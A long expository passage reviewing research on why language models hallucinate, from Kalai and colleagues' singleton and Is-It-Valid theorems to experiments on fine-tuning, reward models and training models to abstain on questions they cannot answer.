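A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free corpus. But both predict new text from the corpus's source poorly, and pretraining optimises prediction. A perfect copy of the source would also make no errors, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The proof therefore has to show that a model that fits the source well, but imperfectly, will err.

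Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing generation with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a plausible string of text and has to label it valid or an error. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. Any language model can act as this classifier. It computes the probability of the string and labels it valid if the probability is above a threshold. The theorem is

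err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here E is the set of plausible errors, V is the set of valid strings, and |E| and |V| are their sizes. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a string it generates is in E. err_IIV is its misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid test with the threshold 1/|E|. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates strings it would label valid and how often those strings occur in the training distribution.

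The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first kind occurs when the model labels an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Now suppose the model labels valid strings as errors because it gives each a probability of 1/|E| or less. If such low-probability strings make up a share q of the training text, they account for q/2 of the test. A calibrated model must also generate low-probability strings with total probability at least q − δ. Valid strings can supply at most |V|/|E| of that total, since there are only |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

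For example, a birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and a model that never learned this one gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the right date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_IIV is 0.5. The miscalibration δ is zero because the model labels nothing valid. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 0.005, or about 99.5%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

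A model that always replies "I don't know" to this question makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. That reply never occurs in the training text, so the model's miscalibration δ is 1 and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero. A model has to be miscalibrated to avoid errors on facts it can't learn.

Pretraining works against such miscalibration. Suppose the strings a model would label valid make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of what the model generates. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor would then improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, so a model with a large δ can still reduce its loss if it is flexible enough to make the adjustment. A small δ is a much weaker condition than full calibration, since δ concerns only one threshold.

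When there are many questions, the theorem uses the largest number of valid replies to any one question and the smallest number of wrong replies to any one question. It also assumes that the questions a model receives in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it doesn't hold.

### The singleton theorem

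The Is-It-Valid theorem is useful only if we can know how often a model would misclassify. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive this rate from the training data. In their setting, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with another. Each training example is a question with either the right answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

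The share of singletons in a corpus indicates how much is missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. So a new statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks.

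For those missing birthdays, the model's probabilities can't depend on the right answer, so we can imagine drawing that answer after training. Suppose the model, acting as a classifier, labels 40% of the dates valid. It then has a 60% chance of rejecting the right date, and it accepts about 40% of the wrong ones, for an average misclassification rate of 50%. Any other percentage gives the same average. Twice 50% is 100%, so the model's overall error rate must be at least roughly the share of questions whose answers are missing.

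The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability over the random draws of answers and training examples, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for bad luck in sampling. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this bound and also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is, again with 99% probability, at most

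sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on error for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the calibrated model in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none | 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

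Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The table shows that this figure is only the large-sample limit. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is about 8%, and with 10,000 there is no guarantee at all. Even with unlimited data, the bound for birthdays is 19.5%, because of the term 2/364. Miscalibration lowers the bound further. With 100 million examples, a δ of 0.10 would reduce it from 18% to 8%. A model trained on less data doesn't necessarily make fewer errors, but the proof can't rule that out.

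The summary also doesn't make clear what the 20% is a share of. In the theorem, it is a share of training examples, not of different facts. Suppose the other 800 of the 1,000 birthday statements in the corpus are all about the same ten celebrities. The singleton rate is still 0.20, although 200 of the 210 people, or 95%, appear only once. The error rate likewise weights each question by how often people ask it, so each celebrity counts for much more than each of the other people.

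The errors also don't have to fall on the singletons. The calibrated model in the supplement memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and makes errors only on questions whose answers never appeared. The singletons are used only to estimate how common those questions are. Real models often fail to learn a fact from a single mention, which would add errors that the theorem doesn't count.

### An experiment with controlled repetition

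Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated the records unevenly, so that almost every record appeared many times in some training sets and only once in others. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own.

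As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so singletons weren't the only thing that changed. Because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, a false-record rate of 50% with 100% singletons doesn't contradict it. Bigram models are also crude enough to splice together parts of different records, and Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer memory hallucinated less. Miao and Kearns used the theorem as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality.

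They then deliberately miscalibrated the models while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In the bigram models, they gave extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 records, which in some cases halved the rate of false records.

They repeated the experiment with four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. To worsen T5-Small's calibration, they took a training set with 27.65% singletons and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucinations fell by about 40%.

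The effect depended on timing, however. The same treatment at the start of training made no difference to the final hallucination rate in the T5 models. In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, while late repetition increased them. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect in any of the four models. These results are consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but doesn't guarantee that a model will reach it.

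Miao and Kearns think the treatment works by making a model overconfident about some of the facts it has learned, so that it generates those facts more often and uncertain ones less often. That helps when the model can choose its subject, but it may not help when the model has to answer a question about a particular stranger. When they tested T5-Small on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", its errors levelled off after the treatment but kept falling slowly without it. None of these tests measured abstention, so the 40% drop doesn't mean that the model learned to recognise what it didn't know.

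The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect in small models with artificial data. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory.

### Errors that singletons do not explain

Capital cities appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem gives no minimum error rate for them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. Invented academic references are among the best-known hallucinations, although the same reasoning suggests they should be rare. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their theorem gives only a lower bound. They suggest that neural networks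 may store titles less reliably than a database would.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists poor models as the second main cause of errors. One example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't tell whether to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", because the last two words are "out of" whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong on them at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

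Limited memory can have a similar effect in much larger models. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has to recognise which statements belong to a fixed list of facts. They count every statement outside the list as false, so there are no unseen truths. Suppose the model always accepts the facts on the list but also wrongly accepts a share ε of the false statements. When facts are very sparse among plausible statements, the minimum memory it needs is

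log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

Accepting one false statement in 8 takes 3 bits of memory per fact, and accepting only one in 1,024 takes 10. Each halving of the false acceptances takes another bit per fact. Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training loss and a fixed memory limit, the best strategy is to give all the facts and some false statements the same high confidence, rather than to spread uncertainty evenly. They found this pattern in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on book identification numbers.

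This may help explain invented references, since even a model with billions of weights has to share them among many kinds of knowledge. It also accounts for false answers that look certain, which the singleton theorem does not, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates would satisfy that theorem. But Guo and Li's main analysis concerns judging statements, which is a somewhat different task from writing an answer.

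The singleton theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when some unseen statements are more plausible than others in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against results newer than the models' training data. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct proposals. So the probability a model gives to unseen statements can produce discoveries as well as errors. If the unseen statements it favours are each 50% likely to be true, we would expect one discovery for every hallucination. The theorem also overstates the minimum error rate for the many everyday facts that follow partial patterns. For example,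 a person's name gives a clue to their country.

### Distribution shift as an additional factor

Kalai and colleagues accept that distribution shift causes errors. Their preprint analyses arbitrary facts and poor models at length, then briefly lists problems that are too hard to compute, distribution shift, and falsehoods in the training data as "additional factors". Their example of shift is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which they think may be unlikely in training data and may lead some models to answer wrongly. The example is doubtful because the riddle is old and widely told. A model might instead answer "lead" because lead is so often associated with weight, the kind of error that Hu and colleagues attribute to common patterns.

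Kalai and colleagues also consider shift as a cause of DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but conclude that a poor model may be the greater factor. The word's tokens are D, EEP, SEE and K, so its letters are hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the question was about equally unfamiliar to both, and shift alone can't explain why only one failed.

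This ranking is a judgement, since nobody in this work measured what share of errors each factor causes. The *Nature* article also omits the passage on distribution shift. The proofs do establish that a calibrated model will make errors on arbitrary facts even without any shift.

### Rarity and shift

A defender of the out-of-distribution explanation might reply that a fact seen only once is nearly out of distribution. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives this reply some support. It describes data as a mixture of many small groups, such as images of one species taken from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare. A learning algorithm may do badly on a group until it has seen at least one example. After one example, it can't tell whether the group is merely uncommon, and so worth learning, or so rare that it will hardly ever come up again. To the learner,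 an unseen group may look much like something from outside the distribution.

Models in *PhantomBench* behave similarly on rare and nonexistent concepts, which also fits this view. This suggests that models can learn very little from a few mentions in the training data. It doesn't establish that shift is the cause, since a model that had failed to learn rare facts from a stable source would behave the same way.

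Distribution shift is a difference between two sources of data, so rare items don't count as shifted if they are equally rare in both. In one of Feldman's examples, the frequencies of 50,000 items follow Zipf's law, so the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 draws, about 17% of the draws are items that appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 17% of new draws will be items that the sample lacks, even though the distribution has not changed.

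Rarity and shift can combine when rare things make up a larger share of a test than of the training data. The 2025 paper *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* treats the change from uneven training data to a balanced test as a distribution shift and corrects for it by reweighting the classes. Tests of factual knowledge that deliberately include obscure subjects often create a similar shift.

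A shift in the proportion of questions about facts missing from the training data changes a model's average score without changing any of its answers. Suppose a model is right about every birthday in its training data and wrong about every other birthday. Its error rate is 20% when 20% of the questions concern missing birthdays, and 60% on a test where 60% of them do. The gap between the two scores is an effect of the test's different distribution. But in both cases, the model gets each missing birthday wrong because it never learned the date.

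If "out of distribution" covers anything absent from the training sample, calling a false answer out of distribution adds little to calling it false. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model generates a statement its training data doesn't contain, which they call innovation. Under most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, hallucination always involves innovation. This follows directly from the assumption that the training data contains no falsehoods, since any false statement must then be new. Innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated, and once a model innovates, collecting more training data can't by itself prevent this.

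The two explanations also imply different remedies. Adding a million other people's birthdays to the training data would make a question about Adam Kalai's birthday more typical of that data, by almost any measure of distance. This should help if shift is the problem. The singleton theorem implies that it wouldn't, because other people's birthdays contain no information about his. One page giving his birthday might be enough. The fact-frequency studies support the theorem's prediction, since accuracy on rare facts depended on documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

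### Base models and assistants

These theorems explain why a model trained only to predict text will produce some false answers, but they don't imply that every language model must. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training can also worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

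The theorem already allows for examples of "I don't know" in the pretraining text, and adding more lowers the singleton rate, because a question that appears without an answer doesn't count as a singleton. But a calibrated base model learns from these examples how often people say "I don't know", not when it lacks an answer itself. Suppose 30% of the training examples about each person's birthday say that the writer doesn't know it. The calibrated model in the supplement would then abstain 30% of the time, both on birthdays it had memorised and on birthdays it had never seen. On the unseen ones, it would pick a date at random the other 70% of the time.

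An assistant should abstain much more often on the unseen birthdays than on the memorised ones, but the theorem can't be used to predict whether it will. DeepSeek-V3 had already been post-trained when it invented dates for Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues explain why assistants still guess with a separate argument about tests that give no credit for abstaining.

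## What fine-tuning teaches a model to say when it does not know

Post-training can change how a model responds to questions it can't answer, even if it adds none of the missing facts. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) varied both how unfamiliar a question was and how fine-tuning had treated unfamiliar questions. An unfamiliar question has an ordinary form but needs knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. Kang had earlier led a study of image networks whose predictions drifted towards a constant on inputs far from their training data, and the 2024 paper looks for the same behaviour in language models.

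### The fallback answer

Fine-tuning data often includes questions whose answers the base model never learned. On familiar questions, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer, so the model has little left to learn. On unfamiliar ones, it would have to memorise each answer separately, so it can reduce its loss much more easily by learning what sort of response usually follows such questions. Kang and colleagues call this typical response an intelligent "blind guess", and hypothesise that the model gives the same guess to new unfamiliar questions.

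This guess is the fallback answer. Formally, it is the one distribution over responses, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

P_fallback = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, and sᵢ is the target response or reward rule for example i. The optimal constant solution for image networks has the same form, but its sum covers all the training data.

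Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce target responses. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target, so when the model cannot tell which response is the target, it minimizes its average loss by giving each response a probability equal to how often that response occurs. Suppose the unfamiliar examples are multiple-choice questions, and the target is B for half of them and C for the other half. Giving B and C 50% probability each results in an average loss of 0.69, while giving A, B, C and D 25% each results in 1.39.

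### Changing the fallback by changing the examples

Kang and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On MMLU they fine-tuned two versions of the model. In both versions' training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly for the first version, but were half B and half C for the second. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

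The TriviaQA experiment is closer to real fabrication. The researchers trained one model on the correct answer to every question. They trained a second on the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The third model's training data had the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned to questions at random.

All the models were fine-tuned from the same base model and tested on questions from the same source. As questions became less familiar, the model trained always to answer gave more wrong answers, and the model trained with "I don't know" labels on unfamiliar questions abstained more often. The model trained with random labels abstained about equally often regardless of familiarity, much like the calibrated base model that learns how often people say "I don't know" but not when to say it.

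So the number of abstentions in the training data matters less than which questions they are paired with. If a developer adds abstentions without checking what the model knows, the model may decline to answer questions it could have answered correctly and still make up answers to others.

The formula fits multiple choice better than open questions. When models fabricate answers to open questions, they usually give the right type of answer, whereas a guess that ignored the question might be "Paris" when the model was asked for a birthday. The fallback for open questions presumably depends on the type of answer requested, but not on parts of the question the model doesn't recognize, such as an unknown name.

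### Changing the fallback by changing the reward

Kang and colleagues obtained the same split with reinforcement learning. They used two reward rules on both sets of questions and gave the MMLU models a fifth option, E, for abstaining.

| Reply | Reward when abstaining costs as much as an error | Reward when abstaining costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong | −3 | −3 |
| Abstention | −3 | 0 |

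If a model can't tell which of four answers is right, a random guess earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

That is better than −3 but worse than 0, so a model that doesn't know the answer does best to pick a letter when abstaining scores −3 and to abstain when it scores 0. On open trivia questions a guess is much less likely to be right, but even a 1% chance earns −2.95 on average, which is still slightly better than −3. As questions became less familiar, the models increasingly guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0, as these averages predict.

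In these experiments, unfamiliarity affected when the fallback response appeared, and training determined whether it was a fabrication or an abstention. Because the researchers changed only the labels or the rewards, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between two finished assistants. The results also limit how much distribution shift can explain by itself, since equally unfamiliar questions led to fabrication or abstention depending on the training.

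When people can't check every reply, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Kang and colleagues found that reward models have fallbacks too. A reward model tended to score any unfamiliar reply as correct if all the unfamiliar replies in its training data were correct, and as false if they were all false. A reward model that overrates claims it can't check will encourage the model trained on its scores to invent such claims.

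To avoid this, the researchers trained a "conservative" reward model on replies sampled from its own base model. Where that base model lacked knowledge, its replies were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on replies from GPT-3.5. The task was to write biographies and summarise plots, and an automated checker counted the true and false facts:

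| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about the old puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth. In long answers, a model can fall back on leaving out details instead of abstaining completely.

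### Unfamiliarity and distance from the data

Kang and colleagues describe unfamiliar questions as lying outside the pretraining distribution, but they measured unfamiliarity by how poorly the base model answered, not by distance from any data. They showed the base model a few sample questions with answers, then the test question. For TriviaQA, the unfamiliarity score was the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts. For MMLU, it was the negative logarithm of the base model's probability for the right answer.

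These scores measure only whether the base model could produce the answer. A fact can score as unfamiliar because it never appeared in the pretraining text, or because the model saw it but failed to learn it or can't retrieve it from a particular name. The circularity objection therefore applies if someone cites this experiment as evidence that distance from the data causes errors. It doesn't undermine the finding about fallbacks, because the researchers scored the questions with the base model and then predicted how versions fine-tuned in different ways would respond.

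The experiment has other limits. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also used only one 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it separately for each task, whereas commercial assistants are trained on many tasks at once.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Training a model to answer unfamiliar questions may also damage what it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first tested the base model on each fact with ten prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. One unknown fact was that Benedict is in Hubbard County, and the base model placed it in Louisiana, New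 Mexico, Washington and Texas. They divided known facts into three groups by how often greedy decoding gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked while it had learned only a few of the unknown facts, and fell as it learned the rest. A simple linear formula described the results well:

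accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training.

Training on unknown answers to "Where is [place] located?" could also increase errors on other kinds of question, such as "Who founded [company]?", although the effect was smaller. A model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of the most reliably known facts right when the researchers stopped training early, but 55.8% when they continued until it had learned all the unknown facts.

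Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of producing answers that its knowledge doesn't support. This would fit the fallback account, but their main measure is accuracy on facts that the base model often knew, so many of the new errors come from slips or forgetting and are not fabrications in the sense used here. A habit of inventing answers to unfamiliar questions would not by itself explain why a model starts getting familiar ones wrong.

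### Why the errors spread

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares the learned-habit explanation with two others. One is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The other is interference, in which learning a fact about one name alters the stored answers for similar names.

Researchers taught small Qwen models locations for invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With codes, it fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the models learned.

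The size of the loss also followed the degree of resemblance. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal activations were for invented and real places, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. They then taught it 10,000 facts with each type of name:

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
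| Name with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that stores each answer under an internal vector for the name, called a key. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" for Milan by approximately

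learning rate × push towards "Greece" × overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan.

If the keys overlap a lot, many such changes can add up until "Greece" replaces "Italy" as the answer for Milan. A random code pushes just as hard towards its answer, but its key overlaps less with Milan's.

This is good evidence against a simple capacity limit. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit, because a model can easily tell a code from a place name and might learn to guess only for codes. The tests also used real places whose countries the model had known reliably, so they show how fine-tuning can damage existing knowledge but don't contradict the finding that unfamiliar examples set the fallback for questions the model could never answer.

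Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught a small Qwen model the birth years, death years, university subjects and universities of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these people, but replaced all the examples of one kind, such as university subjects, with facts about people it had never seen. Accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people the model already knew. The drop was smaller when some known examples of that kind remained in the training data.

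The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the harmful examples. Accuracy dropped by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

Dang and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when computing the next one. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name. This could explain why its fallback answer is much the same whoever the question is about. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, however. When the researchers added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers, accuracy recovered on a set of real-world questions, but the weight on names in those questions fell further.

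Models can also apply newly learned facts where they don't belong. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) tested this "priming" with 1,320 texts and found that the probability a model gave to a text's key words before training on that text predicted how strong the priming would be. This result concerns how learned facts spread, not whether a model answers or abstains.

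### Preventing the damage

Gekhman and colleagues found that the two simplest remedies, stopping training early and removing the unknown facts, both avoided most of the harm. Training only on the facts the base model knew most reliably gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts it got right only some of the time.

Kaplan and colleagues tried updating only the attention layers. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on facts it already knew, compared with 78% after standard fine-tuning. When the model should learn the new facts, they recommend self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. With this method, accuracy on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Both methods also worked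 on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, where the drop was 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

The order of the examples can also help. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and saved a small set of known ones for the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, the model did nearly as well as one trained entirely on known facts. Mixing the same examples at random worked less well.

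These methods protect existing knowledge, but they don't teach a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues tested that separately by changing the answers to unknown training questions to "I don't know". Their results, converted here into shares of all test questions at the point of early stopping, were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
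| The real answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 35% |

The new labels reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and correct answers by about 7. They also prevented the later decline, as accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% until the end of training.

### Whether abstention carries over to other questions

Nobody can label every question a model will receive, so abstention is much more useful if it carries over to new kinds of question. Suppose a model abstains reliably on unfamiliar trivia but invents answers about medicine because its training included abstentions only for trivia. The medical questions would be out of distribution relative to post-training, so the out-of-distribution explanation could account for the invented answers, though in a narrower form than the usual claim about pretraining data.

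Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that abstention is a "meta-skill" that generalizes. They compared the base model's answers with the correct ones, then fine-tuned it to add "I am sure" where the two matched and "I am unsure" where they didn't. On subjects left out of training, they measured how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The results modestly support a general skill, since R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and worse in the other two. With LLaMA-13B on one dataset, the score rose from 64.1 to 77.3, but with LLaMA-7B it fell from 78.1 to 74.6.

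More recent work with reinforcement learning is more encouraging. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on others. One version received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Another also received 0 for an abstention. The researchers compared them with a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. Averaged over three question sets not used in training, and without access to outside documents, the results were:

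| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 29% | 56% | 15% | 79% |
| Reward that treats abstentions as errors | 35% | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward of 0 for abstentions | 28% | 22% | 50% | 31% |
| Supervised "I don't know" labels | 18% | 31% | 51% | 38% |

The two reward rules produced the same contrast that Kang and colleagues found, but with a newer model and new questions. The models in the last two rows abstained at almost the same rate, but the one trained with supervised labels gave far fewer correct answers, so it was worse at choosing when to abstain.

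The difference was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with supervised labels abstained on 91% of them, while the one trained with a reward of 0 for abstentions abstained on 3% and solved 85%. The supervised model had carried abstention over from facts to arithmetic, but so broadly that it was almost useless. Another model, fine-tuned only on correct answers, solved 16%, so supervised training on factual questions seems to have damaged mathematical ability too. Some of the 91% may therefore have been problems the supervised model could no longer solve.

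Learning to abstain on mathematics problems can also carry over to factual questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on competition problems almost eliminated abstention. They then replaced 10% of the problems with versions that lacked essential information and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of factual questions with no answer, such as "where are all aliens located?", and Llama 3.1 8B on 70%. Without the altered problems, both models abstained on 1%. Accuracy on solvable mathematics fell by a few points in most tests.

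However, nobody can answer the question about aliens, whereas plenty of people know Adam Kalai's birthday. A model might recognise a question that nobody can answer from its content alone, but to recognise one that only others can answer, it needs some signal of what it has learned. The tests by Shi and colleagues also included no answerable factual questions, so the high rates don't show whether the models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

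In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on questions about who held a role or relationship at a given time, some of which had no valid answer. What the models learned about when to abstain clearly failed to transfer to other subjects. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions about supplied passages, but also on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier time questions, it abstained on 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect on a 7-billion-parameter model, raising correct abstentions from 193 to 1,062 and needless ones from 19 to 330.

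The reward may explain part of this failure. It gave 1 point for a correct abstention, up to 2 for a good answer and nothing for any error. In the original training mixture, 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would average 0.124 points per question. A model that always answered would score higher if it averaged 0.15 points on the answerable ones. In a balanced mixture, with half the questions unanswerable, it would need to average more than 1 point on the answerable ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the model largely ignored abstention after training on the original mixture and always abstained after training on the balanced one, as the fallback formula would predict.

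*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method compares a group of replies to the same question. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining gets the highest reward in them, and the model can settle on abstaining before it learns which questions it could answer.

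*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that use supplied documents as well as their own knowledge, measuring how often they abstained on unanswerable questions and attempted answerable ones. Fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter model for abstention raised its rate of correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but it then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. Another fine-tuned model, from *Abstain-R1* (2026), abstained correctly 88% of the time and attempted 73% of the answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* had reported that this model's abstention carried over to subjects outside its training, including obscure questions about South Indian classical music. In the *DeclineCraft* tests, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly as often as the *Abstain-R1* model and attempted 79% of the answerable questions. The fine-tuned models had become more cautious, but no better than other models at telling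 answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

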